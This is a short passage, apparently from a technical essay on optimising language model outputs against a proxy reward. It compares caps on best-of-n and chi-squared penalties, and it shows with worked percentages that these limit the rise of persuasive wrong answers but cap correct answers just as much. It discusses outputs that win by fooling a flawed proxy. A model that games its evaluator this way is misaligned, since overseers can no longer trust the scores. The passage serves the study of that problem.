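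The objection is weaker against a cap on n or a chi-squared penalty, because these limit how much more common any output can become, whether or not it is familiar. With a maximum weight of 3, persuasive wrong answers can rise from 4% to at most 12%, even if nobody knows they exist. But good outputs face the same limit, so if only 4% of a model's answers were correct, the cap would keep accuracy at or below 12%, however good the proxy. To suppress bad outputs without holding back good ones, a developer needs a way to tell them apart, such as more labels for top-ranked outputs or a checker that tests what the proxy misses.
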